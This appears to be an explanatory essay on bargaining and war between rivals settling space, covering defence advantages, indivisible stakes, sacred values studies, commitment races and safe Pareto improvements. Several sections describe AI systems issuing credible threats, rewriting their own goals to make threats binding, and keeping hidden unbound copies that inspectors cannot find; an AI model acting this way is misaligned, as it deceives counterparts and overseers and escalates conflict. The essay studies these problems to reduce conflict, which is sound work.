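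Beliefs about the balance between attack and defence in orbit matter too. Townsend (2018), in *Space*, explains that these beliefs shape military doctrine, which determines what equipment space forces buy, and the equipment then reinforces the beliefs. If two countries both believed that attack had the advantage, they might buy weapons that gave each a real reason to fear a first strike.

The distance between Earth and Mars currently offers some protection, because a missile would take months to arrive and its target could move in that time. But Sandberg expects this protection to shrink as space travel improves. A solar system might then become so easy to cross that hostile groups couldn't safely share it, while galaxies would still be too far apart for quick attacks. He stresses that this is uncertain and depends partly on physics.

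A newly reached star system may be especially hard to defend. The first group to arrive might have only a few ships and no network of sensors, so a rival that arrived two years later with twice as many ships could win. One informal guess is that this vulnerable stage would last about 20 years, until the first group had built part of a Dyson swarm. A head start of several centuries would probably let the first group keep the system, but one of only a year or two might lead to a close fight, in which striking first matters most.

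An informal estimate suggests that a defender needs only a fifth to a twentieth of the attacker's effort once both sides have Dyson swarms around neighbouring stars. The defender can see an attack develop near its own star, move collectors out of the way and repair the damage with local materials. The attacker has to destroy the swarm without knowing what defences it will meet, and then keep the defender's surviving ships from coming back. The arguments for a defensive advantage are reasonable, but the ratio is a guess.

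A surprise attack might do much better than that ratio suggests. Vaporising a swarm with the mass of Mercury would take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ joules, which a star like the Sun gives off in less than two hours. An attacker couldn't aim all of that energy perfectly, but a defender whose collectors stayed on predictable orbits would be taking a large risk. The estimate seems plausible only for a defender that keeps sensors, spare collectors and weapons ready all the time. This armed peace would use up resources even if war never came.

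The expansion of the universe will eventually carry galaxies that aren't gravitationally bound to each other so far apart that not even light can cross between them. Rivals in those galaxies could then no longer attack each other, but they also couldn't trade or correct mistaken beliefs about each other.

### Why strong defence makes early grabs last

If attackers are at a disadvantage, p_f is smaller than p_s, which widens the bargaining range. Suppose A wins with probability 0.4 when it attacks and 0.7 when B does, and each side would again lose 0.1 by fighting. A will accept as little as 0.3, and B will leave A as much as 0.8. The range is 0.5 wide, compared with 0.2 when attacking is neither an advantage nor a disadvantage.

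Strong defence makes peace easier, but it also protects very unequal divisions. If A reached 80% of the stars first, B would have a 30% chance of winning a war it started, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 10% of the stars. B could therefore expect only 20% from an attack, which is no more than it already had. If attacking brought no disadvantage and B had a 45% chance of winning whoever struck first, it could expect 35% and would fight unless A reduced its share to 65%. Strong defence therefore lets A keep an extra 15% of the stars.

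Wiblin concludes that the division of the universe will depend almost entirely on a relatively brief period of settlement, after which each galaxy stays with whoever took it first. This gives rivals more reason to race. In the contest model, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. Suppose the first to arrive keeps a galaxy 60% of the time and otherwise loses it to the other. Ignoring losses from later fighting, the difference is a fifth of the galaxy's value, so each side spends 5% of that value on the race. If the first to arrive keeps the galaxy 95% of the time, each is willing to spend 22.5%. Strong defence might therefore increase waste in the race by more than it reduces losses in later wars, if the rivals have that much to spend.

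It can also create a reason to attack while settlements are young. Suppose a rival could capture a settlement with probability 0.9 today but only 0.2 after a century of building defences, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the settlement's value by fighting. The fall of 0.7 in the rival's chance of success is much larger than the combined losses of 0.2, so the rival is tempted to attack early, like a declining state considering preventive war. The most dangerous period may be just before the defences that would keep the peace are ready. An agreement on borders would do the most good if the rivals made it before they reached the stars it covered, while neither had anything there to attack or defend.

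### Attackers who don't want to conquer

An attacker that only wants more resources has little reason to invade a galaxy if the war would use up more than it could capture. But some attackers might accept a net loss of resources. Sandberg gives the example of a radical negative utilitarian civilisation, which prioritises reducing suffering over creating happiness. If a neighbour used vast resources in ways that caused some suffering, this civilisation might want to destroy those resources even if it could never use them itself.

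Strong defence means that such an attack takes more resources, but it doesn't remove the motive. If the attacker has to spend five units of resources for every unit its rival loses, attacking makes sense only if it cares more than five times as much about the rival's loss as about its own. Ordinary rivalry or mild spite is probably too weak for that, but a civilisation that believed its neighbour was torturing trillions of minds might attack even at a ratio of twenty to one. Wiblin points out that such an attacker might get what it wants with far fewer resources by negotiating. The neighbour could stop the practices that cause suffering in exchange for resources or a promise of peace, and keep most of what it values.

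Young civilisations are the other obvious exception. Humanity lives on one planet whose position is predictable far into the future, so it has none of the defensive advantages of a dispersed galaxy. Wiblin thinks people could almost certainly put backups of civilisation on unpredictable orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years. Only a civilisation within 500 light years could see signs of industry on Earth and hit it with a beam in that time. That region contains roughly two million stars, about one in 100,000 in the Milky Way. A civilisation farther away might have noticed life on Earth long before industry began, but it has had hundreds of millions of years to attack and hasn't done so.

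Dispersal would also fail against a weapon that could reach every hiding place. The usual example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in which empty space falls into a more stable state. A bubble of the new state would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with practically no warning. Physicists don't know whether vacuum decay is possible, or whether anyone could trigger it.

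Sandberg calls vacuum decay "only a local problem" because the universe is expanding too fast for one bubble to reach all of it. But for rivals who start from Earth, that local region could include everything they hope to settle. A bubble that began here today could eventually reach every galaxy that a ship leaving today could reach. If it began billions of years later, the most distant settlers might already be out of range.

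If such a weapon existed and a losing side might use it, neither side could expect to gain much from war, and rivals who cared about keeping their stars would accept almost any division of them rather than fight. The weapon wouldn't deter someone who wanted to end all life, and it would let a small group demand a great deal from everyone else. The danger would also grow with the number of independent groups that could build it. If a million civilisations each had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, by accident or on purpose, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

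The only protection would be to stop anyone from building the weapon. If triggering vacuum decay took an enormous amount of energy, the rivals could agree to limit how much energy any one group controlled and to inspect one another for the necessary equipment. But several groups could secretly combine their resources, and across interstellar distances an inspector's report might arrive centuries too late. Inspectors stationed in every star system could act sooner if they had the power to stop a project themselves, though whoever controlled them would then have a force inside every rival's territory.

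## Stakes that seem impossible to divide

Command of a force that inspects a million star systems is harder for two rivals to divide than the systems themselves. Suppose A and B dispute a single object, worth 1 to each, that only one of them can have. If A would win a war with probability p = 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If either side gets the object peacefully, the other gets nothing and would rather fight.

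### Ways to divide an indivisible thing

Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that many real disputes fit it. Most involve several issues, and even when only two outcomes are possible, the sides can pay each other, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. European princes used to buy and sell land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

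In the example, A could keep the object and pay B between 0.3 and 0.5 of the object's value, and both would do better than by fighting. Slantchev gives a case with joint ownership. Two countries dispute land that contains an oil well worth $8 billion and a river worth $2 billion, and war is worth $4.5 billion to A and $2.5 billion to B. If A takes the well and B takes the river, B gets $0.5 billion less than it expects from war. If B also gets a tenth of the oil profits, B has $2.8 billion and A has $7.2 billion, which is more than either expects from war.

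Joint ownership doesn't work for every dispute. In the talks to end the Korean War, the Americans wanted to let prisoners choose whether to go home, and the North Koreans wanted all of their prisoners back. Letting half of them choose would have satisfied neither principle, though a concession on some other issue might have helped.

Fearon therefore asks what stops leaders from using these methods. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The candidates could have taken turns as king, but this would have broken so many conventions that domestic politics made the throne indivisible.

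A rival can pay for the disputed object only if it owns something else. This limit matters more in space than it did in Louisiana. If the rivals are disputing control over everything they will ever have, A can pay only out of what it will own afterwards, and B has to trust A to pay.

### A lottery instead of a war

Powell argues that both sides can do better than war even without payments. A lottery can replace a war over an indivisible object, just as it can replace a war between risk-seeking agents. If A and B draw lots with the same odds they would have in a war, A can expect 0.6 and B 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from fighting. Both prefer a lottery to war if it gives A between a 50% and a 70% chance of winning.

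Whoever loses the draw has a reason to fight, because accepting the result gives the loser nothing, while fighting is still worth 0.3 to B or 0.5 to A. Powell compares this to arbitration, which companies use to avoid an expensive lawsuit but which is pointless if the loser can go to court anyway. He concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because nobody can make the loser keep the agreement.

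A consolation prize could persuade the loser to accept the result, but a winner able to give B compensation worth 0.3 could have bought the object from B without a draw. Alternatively, the draw could change the balance of power. B would accept defeat if its chance of winning a war afterwards were no more than 0.1, because it would lose at least as much by fighting as it could expect to gain. The sides might hand their weapons to a neutral party, which would give them all to the winner, but they would have to trust that party.

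People sometimes accept the result of a lottery even when nothing forces them to. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, put 198 students in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In each round, a pair could let a coin flip decide who got a prize worth a dollar. If either player refused the flip or its result, both spent money in a contest for the prize. A purely selfish player who lost the flip should always have refused the result, since they could expect to gain about 25 cents from the contest and nothing from accepting.

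| How the flip came about | Pairs that saw the flip | Losers who accepted | Rounds without a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed on every pair | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Chosen, free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Chosen, 5 cents each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

The small fee seems to have filtered out people who didn't intend to accept a loss, but it also put off so many pairs that contests became more common overall. A loser who accepted could hope for the same treatment in the next round, which gave players a reason for patience that a theory of selfish players rules out. Kimbrough and colleagues left the final round out of their analysis, partly because behaviour changed near the end. The loser of a lottery for control of the universe would lack that reason for patience, because there would be no next round.

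The stronger side also has to accept the odds. *Parity Promotes Peace*, which studies a similar contest, finds that in theory a fair coin prevents conflict only between sides of roughly equal strength. If A would win a war with probability 0.7, war is worth 0.6 to it after subtracting the damage from fighting, while a fair coin is worth only 0.5. A weighted draw solves this if both sides agree on the weights. In the paper's experiment, the fair coin reduced conflict even between quite unequal players, so some stronger players accepted the coin although they had a better chance of winning by fighting.

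### Control of the first superintelligence

Suppose whoever controls the first superintelligent AI can decide what happens to every galaxy. Taking turns would fail, because whoever went first could keep control permanently.

Two sides that can't divide an AI can still divide the resources it controls, such as galaxies. They could build one system with instructions to use 60% of all resources for A's aims and 40% for B's. If both sides value resources linearly, they would value this split as much as a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of controlling everything and B a 40% chance. If they instead value resources by the square root of their share, the split is worth 0.77 to A and 0.63 to B, while the lottery is worth only 0.6 and 0.4.

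Giving each government a veto over changes to the AI's instructions and over its use as a weapon could protect the arrangement. The vetoes would not cover every decision, because the AI would make far too many for two governments to approve each one. However, a side that lost less from delay could withhold its approval until it got a larger share.

Unlike most lotteries, a lottery for sole control of the AI is self-enforcing, because the loser is too weak to fight once the winner has the AI. The loser might still fight between the draw and the transfer. The sides could remove that danger by having the AI make the draw itself and reveal the result only after it had taken effect.

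Each of these schemes requires both sides to know what the AI will do and to know that neither side can secretly control it. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. But the rivals need to trust the first such system before it can enforce a contract between them. If they can't inspect it well enough to trust it, they can't divide control, no matter how many galaxies there are to share.

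### One set of rules for all of space

Most laws don't need to be the same everywhere. People in one galaxy could ban something that people in another consider the purpose of life. Forethought warns that a majority ruling all of space could ban things it doesn't particularly care about but a minority values highly. Separate territories avoid this, as does letting the minority buy an exemption.

Some rules have to apply everywhere because breaking them in one place affects every other place. A ban on triggering vacuum decay would be useless if one galaxy opted out, and so would a ban on probes that ignore borders. Taking turns doesn't help either, since a single year without these bans could be enough for a probe to leave or vacuum decay to start.

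The sides can still trade control over one universal rule for control over another. Suppose writing the first rule is worth 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, and writing the second is worth the reverse. Each side can expect 0.5 if they toss a coin over who writes both, but gets 0.8 if each writes the rule it cares about more. A lottery over who writes all the rules also carries the risk that the winner will write one that takes everything from the loser.

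A veto over new universal rules would keep the list of rules short, but it could also block a ban on a newly discovered weapon. All this trading leaves the rivals with a few bans and some authority to enforce them. The galaxies can be physically divided, but the power to assign them and punish trespassers may not be divisible. Mixed inspection crews and local forces that each side can see would partly divide that power, at least over short distances.

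### Values that cover the whole universe

Suppose B wants there to be no suffering anywhere and considers one suffering animal as bad as a galaxy full of them. A doesn't want suffering for its own sake but would put up with some. If they divide the galaxies 60 to 40, B's share is worthless to it, because A's share will contain some suffering. Giving B control of every galaxy in alternate centuries would fail for the same reason.

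But B doesn't need any galaxies if A obeys one rule. If A takes everything and the rule reduces what it can achieve by a tenth, A gets 0.9 and B gets all it wants. A would prefer this to war as long as the rule reduced the value of the prize by less than half. In effect, B gives up its territory in exchange for a veto over one kind of act.

B also has less to gain from war than its military strength suggests. If it has a 40% chance of winning, and a win gives it only a 50% chance of preventing all suffering, war is worth 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it. If B counts the suffering the war causes, it has failed to prevent all suffering as soon as the fighting starts.

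Compromise is hard when two demands directly contradict each other. One of Tomasik's deep ecologists might insist that real wild animals, which hunt and starve, survive somewhere. A single planet of them would satisfy the ecologist but completely defeat B's aim. Robot animals might satisfy both sides if the ecologist cares only about how nature looks. Otherwise, dividing territory, taking turns and granting vetoes all fail, and so does compensation if each side values this one demand above everything else it wants. The remaining option is a lottery, but the loser would be tempted to fight.

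Most people who oppose suffering probably care how much of it there is, which makes a deal much easier. Forethought notes that on many views bads weigh more heavily than goods. Suppose B thinks one unit of resources spent on causing suffering cancels out a thousand spent well, and A would devote 1% of its territory to things that cause suffering. If they split the galaxies equally, B counts its own half as 0.5 and the suffering in A's half as −5, for a total of −4.5. If B instead gives up its half to A, and A agrees to cut the harmful share by 95%, B's total rises to −0.5, even if B sees no value in anything else A does.

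Someone would then have to check that A kept its promise in every galaxy for billions of years. Once the expansion of the universe has separated the galaxies, nobody can inspect A's galaxies or punish A for breaking the promise. B may therefore want to stay near A or have a say in the design of whatever A sends out. B's demand also makes sense as a motive for war only if it is limited to places that people or their machines could affect. If it covered everywhere, and other life was suffering beyond the reach of anyone from Earth, the demand would already have failed and B would have nothing left to fight for.

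### Stakes that the parties make indivisible

People can also make a divisible thing indivisible by the way they think and talk about it. Hassner (2021), in *What Is Sacred Space*, argues that sacred places and violence are linked. According to Powell, Hassner holds that people often see such places as inherently indivisible, and that disputed territory comes to seem more indivisible the longer the dispute lasts. Breger (2021) describes many people on both sides in Jerusalem as thinking that if you don't control a place absolutely, you have nothing.

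Goddard puts more weight on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain. A government that calls a hill useful for its defence can later accept something else that defends it equally well. If it calls the hill a gift from God, its supporters may treat any exchange as a betrayal. Leaders can do this on purpose to force the other side to concede, as Slantchev points out, but the tactic fails badly if both sides use it.

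Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, is more optimistic that sacred land can be divided. From 1972, successive Israeli governments called Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel handed over Gaza's governance in 1993 and removed the remaining settlers in 2005. Sosis thinks scholars have confused sacred land with sacred sites and objects. A shrine has clear boundaries, but people's idea of a holy land may bear little resemblance to any actual territory, so they can give up some of the territory and keep the idea. Distant galaxies that nobody has visited are probably more like holy lands, while Earth may be more like a shrine.

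In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people respond to offers of money for conceding something sacred. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Some opposed a compromise but might have accepted it for a large enough benefit. Others, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, ruled out any trade, however much their people would gain. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

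A random third of each group read a peace deal that included a painful compromise. Another third read the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. The table shows one of the two deals each group considered.

| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year to Israel for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
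| Refugees | Give up the right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year to Palestine for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year to each family for ten years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists in all three groups. The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, cutting the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by about half and the odds of strong support for violence among settlers by three quarters. These concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would work, and they were designed to add nothing material. The settlers' deal, for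 example, already ruled out Israel taking in any refugees.

The deals were hypothetical, and people who tell a researcher they support violence may not take part in it. Ginges and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. Still, the same pattern appeared on both sides of the conflict. Atran, quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), reports that offers of money can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, even over issues that did not start out as religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. Control over a powerful AI could probably become sacred in the same way.

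### Is it irrational to refuse?

The angry reaction to money may be rational, because the payment may change what people are agreeing to. Ginges and colleagues call it irrational on the grounds that a better offer should not make people angrier. Suppose a settler would lose 10 by giving up the land and another 5 by having sold it, and the money is worth 1. The deal is worth −10 without the money and −14 with it, so the settler is right to resent the money. If an equal sacrifice by the other side is worth 6 to the settler, the deal with that sacrifice instead of money is worth −4. These preferences are consistent, though unusual for an economic model.

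Jackson and Morelli's warning about tautology applies here, since anyone could explain any refusal by inventing a dislike of being paid. The experiments offer some protection against this because Ginges and colleagues predicted in advance that money would backfire and that symbolic losses for the other side would help. Some of the anger might still be a way to hold out for a better offer, but that makes it harder to explain why concessions with no material value reduced it.

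Atran and Axelrod suggest in *Reframing Sacred Values* that reframing a deal can help to overcome such barriers. If someone rejects a deal and then accepts the same deal in different words, either the wording matters to them, perhaps as a sign of respect, or their choices are inconsistent. A negotiator may not need to know which. The difference matters more for a very capable AI, because better reasoning might remove an inconsistency but would not remove a consistent refusal to sell.

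Such values also weaken Powell's argument for lotteries, which assumes that the sides care only about who ends up with the object. Some people would feel disgraced by gambling with a holy place and might prefer to fight for it at the same odds. If the disgrace is worth d_A to A and d_B to B, some lottery is still better than war for both only when

d_A + d_B < c_A + c_B.

If each side would lose 0.1 from fighting and 0.15 from the disgrace of settling by lottery, no lottery would be acceptable to both, even with a perfect enforcer. An apology or a shared ceremony that reduced each side's disgrace to 0.05 would make some lotteries acceptable again. If Hassner is right that territory comes to seem more indivisible the longer a dispute lasts, rivals would find it easiest to divide the galaxies before either side had spent generations claiming them.

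## Would agents able to bind themselves still fight?

Agents who could bind themselves would avoid many of the wars described so far. A rising power could make a binding promise to leave its rival half the prize. Rivals who feared a surprise attack could both give up the option of striking first. The loser of a lottery would have to accept the result.

Clifton gives two ways advanced AIs might do this better than people. An AI could let its rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood its commitments. Two AIs could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, an arrangement he calls a value handshake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might even change its own goals to make its promises and threats more credible, if others could see at least part of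 those goals.

The rivals would have to choose the successor's goal carefully. Suppose A and B both value resources linearly, and they tell the successor to maximise 0.6 times A's value plus 0.4 times B's. Every star adds more to that total if A gets it, so the successor gives everything to A. If both instead value resources by the square root of their share, the successor gives A about 69% and B 31%. Rivals who want a 60 to 40 split would do better to write that split into the successor's goal.

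### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how code could make a promise binding. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. With the same payoffs as before, both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes Tennenholtz's example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

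An extra space in one copy of CliqueBot would make both defect. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", doesn't need an exact match. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit it, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) derives this from the theorem in its title. Roughly, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate,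 which would make the statement true. The theorem therefore implies that such a proof exists.

Such programs are hard to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that some designs cooperate when one would expect them to defect. What happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a similar program, was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it. Programs that run star systems would presumably be much longer, and so even harder to predict.

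Binding programs also don't determine which agreement the agents will make. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing only its own program. In the running example, programs could enforce any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, but A would prefer 0.7 and B would prefer 0.5.

### What each side would have to check

B still has to know that the program it reads controls what A does. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that someone may change the code after the inspection. A chip with a hidden switch could also load a different program once the inspectors had left. A might also keep an unbound copy of itself somewhere else, with its own factories and weapons, and B would not learn of that copy by reading the official program.

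Suppose a treaty would be worth 0.4 to B and war now would be worth 0.3. If A has a hidden copy that can later seize everything, the treaty leaves B with nothing, so B should sign only if it thinks the chance of such a copy is below 25%. If each side would instead lose only one planetary system in a war over 2 × 10²¹ stars, B would have to put the chance below about one in 10²¹, and no search could plausibly make it that confident.

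The two sides could build a joint successor from parts that both had checked, so neither would need to trust the other's old machines to run it. They would still have to find any hidden copies and hand over their weapons without giving either side a chance to attack halfway through. All this seems much easier while both sides are on one planet than after they have sent out probes.

### What binding would not fix

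In the series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton lists the ways rational agents can end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative. He argues that the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases.

| Cause | Example | Would binding promises and safe disclosure remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A makes a low offer because it can't see B's costs | Yes |
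| No way to commit | A rising power can't promise to share later | Yes |
| An indivisible stake and no workable lottery | The loser of a draw would fight | Yes, if a binding lottery is possible |
| A bad equilibrium | Each defects because it correctly expects the other to | Not necessarily |
| Miscoordination | Each makes a high demand and expects the other to give way | No |
| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | A defects because it thinks B spares only defectors | No |

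If the agents can make binding promises and use DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure, the first three causes can no longer prevent a peaceful equilibrium from existing, but the agents still have to reach it.

Agents can get stuck in a bad equilibrium even when they know exactly what the others will do. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, 3 each if they hunt hares, and nothing if they go after the stag alone. If both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone. Clifton thinks rational agents are unlikely to settle for such an outcome when they can see a better one. He also finds it implausible that an agent would fear being punished for cooperating, since the other agent would have to attack those willing to cooperate and spare those who always defect.

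He worries more about miscoordination, because an agent sometimes has to commit itself before it knows what others have committed to. Better commitment technology doesn't remove that uncertainty, and it could make matters worse, because an agent whose threats are more credible may make more of them and may then have to carry some out.

Agents may also lack these abilities when they most need them. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they could design a transparent successor. An AI that stopped to make itself easier to inspect might fall behind a rival that didn't. Much later, a civilisation might be so complex that its rivals could learn how willing it was to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of it. They might also be unable to tell whether it had disclosed its real secrets.

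### The race to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) explains why agents might rush into incompatible commitments. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would leave it worse off, even if the threat was unfair. It will also threaten others if it expects them to give in. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at the same time, they crash.

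A simple demand game shows how often this might happen. Each side binds itself to demand either 0.6 or 0.4 of the prize before it can see the other's choice.

| | B demands 0.6 | B demands 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 0.6** | War, worth 0.2 to each | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 |
| **A demands 0.4** | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.6 | Each gets 0.5 |

Let q be the chance that the other side demands 0.6. The two demands are then worth:

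- 0.6: 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.4q
- 0.4: 0.4q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.1q

The two expected payoffs are equal when q is one third. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side therefore demands 0.6 one third of the time, and war occurs one time in nine. Each side averages about 0.467, although both could have had 0.5 for certain. Neither side has to choose at random for this to happen, as long as each is unsure what the other will do.

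Outside equilibrium, war can be much more likely. An agent does best to demand 0.6 whenever it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is below one third. If each puts that chance at 20%, both demand 0.6 and they are certain to fight.

There are also two equilibria without war, in which one side demands 0.6 and the other 0.4. If A visibly commits to 0.6 first, B does better by taking 0.4 than by fighting for 0.2. The side that commits first therefore gets 50% more than the other. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that any delay before each AI can verify the other's commitment lets both lock in the high demand. Two rivals 100 light years apart would each have a century to do this before the other could see it.

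An AI might try to avoid the danger by committing to demand 0.6 unless its rival has made the same demand. But a rival that learned of the exception could commit to demanding 0.6 unconditionally, and get 0.6. Each AI therefore has a reason to leave the exception out.

Even agents who want only a fair deal can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One might use Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other might use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose war is worth nothing to either side, A values resources linearly, and B values them by their square root. Nash's rule then gives A two thirds of the prize, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A about 62%. If each side insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to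 about 105% of the prize, and they fight over the extra 5%.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. One of his replies is that people can seldom bind themselves. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't commit to it. An AI might be able to commit to such a threat by changing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to protect its reputation. But he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

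### Would cleverer agents see the trap?

Two exact copies in the same position can avoid conflict. Each can reason that the other will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 0.2 each or 0.5 each, and both demand 0.4. Some theories of rational choice reject this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Rivals with different values and training can't rely on this reasoning.

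Being able to predict each other may make the race worse. If A can work out that B will insist on 0.6, A does best to give way, so B gains by being an agent that predictably insists. A then has a reason to bind itself before it thinks about B. Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean first in this order of reasoning, which may differ from the order in time. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier, while it knows less. An AI might therefore make its most important commitments before it is clever enough to choose them well.

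The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could escape this influence by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster.

Clifton points to a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that could limit the damage in a similar way. B sometimes gives way to a demand it considers unfair, but not often enough for the demand to pay. In the demand game, suppose B thinks that an equal split is fair and gives way to a demand of 0.6 with probability y. A can then expect

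0.6y + 0.2(1 − y),

which is less than 0.5 as long as y is below three quarters. An A that only wants the largest share it can get will ask for 0.5. If A sincerely believes it deserves 0.6 and insists, they fight at least a quarter of the time.

Smaller disagreements lead to less fighting. In the dispute between the two fairness rules, B could give way almost 93% of the time and still leave A nothing to gain by demanding more. They would then fight about 7% of the time instead of always. But this works only if A understands B's policy and B can keep to it. A might also exaggerate what it considers its fair share, hoping that B will revise its own idea of fairness.

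### Making a failed bargain less harmful

If the sides can't be sure of making compatible demands, they might at least agree in advance to do less damage when their demands clash. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements for this purpose in 2022. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, and some better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents can accept such a change without agreeing on what division is fair or who would have won.

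A simple promise to fight less destructively isn't enough. Suppose a clash in the demand game now leaves each side with 0.4 instead of 0.2. If both kept making the high demand a third of the time, each would average about 0.489, up from 0.467. But demanding 0.6 would never be worse than demanding 0.4, and would sometimes be better. Both might therefore always demand 0.6 and end up with only 0.4 each. The sides have to reduce the damage without making high demands more attractive.

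One solution is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

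For this to work, the substitute threat must be harmless to Bob and take no more of Alice's resources than the original. Bob's AI must be equally likely to give in to either threat, and Alice must believe this. She might still choose the original, since both work equally well, so Bob could make his AI slightly less likely to give in to it.

In a dispute over galaxies, a rival might threaten to fill some of them with suffering minds. An AI with a surrogate goal could care as much about stopping the rival from using the same computers to simulate clouds, Clifton's example of a harmless act, as it does about preventing the suffering. If the rival threatened to simulate clouds instead and carried out the threat, it would waste just as many resources, but nobody would suffer.

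**Token games.** *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a method that doesn't change the agents' goals. Its example starts with a game of chicken in which player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 never concedes because it always does better by swerving. Before playing, the two players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and then act as the table sets out.

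| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9 each | −2 each | Draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| One writes "dare", the other "swerve" | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 | Player 2 concedes and they share the 8 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3 each | 4 each | Player 2 concedes and they share the 8 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so whichever choice was better before is still better, and the players have no reason to play differently. Even if each expects the other to swerve, both prefer the new game. The argument assumes that players play two games with the same structure the same way and never choose an option that is always worse.

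This method can't improve the demand game above. Every outcome except war already uses the whole prize, so no agreement can improve those outcomes for both sides. A formula of this kind that leaves payoffs of 0.4 and 0.6 unchanged must also leave 0.2 unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that in almost any game where the players' total payoff varies, they can get around such limits by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write. But two rivals competing for all the reachable galaxies might have no outsider to sell to.

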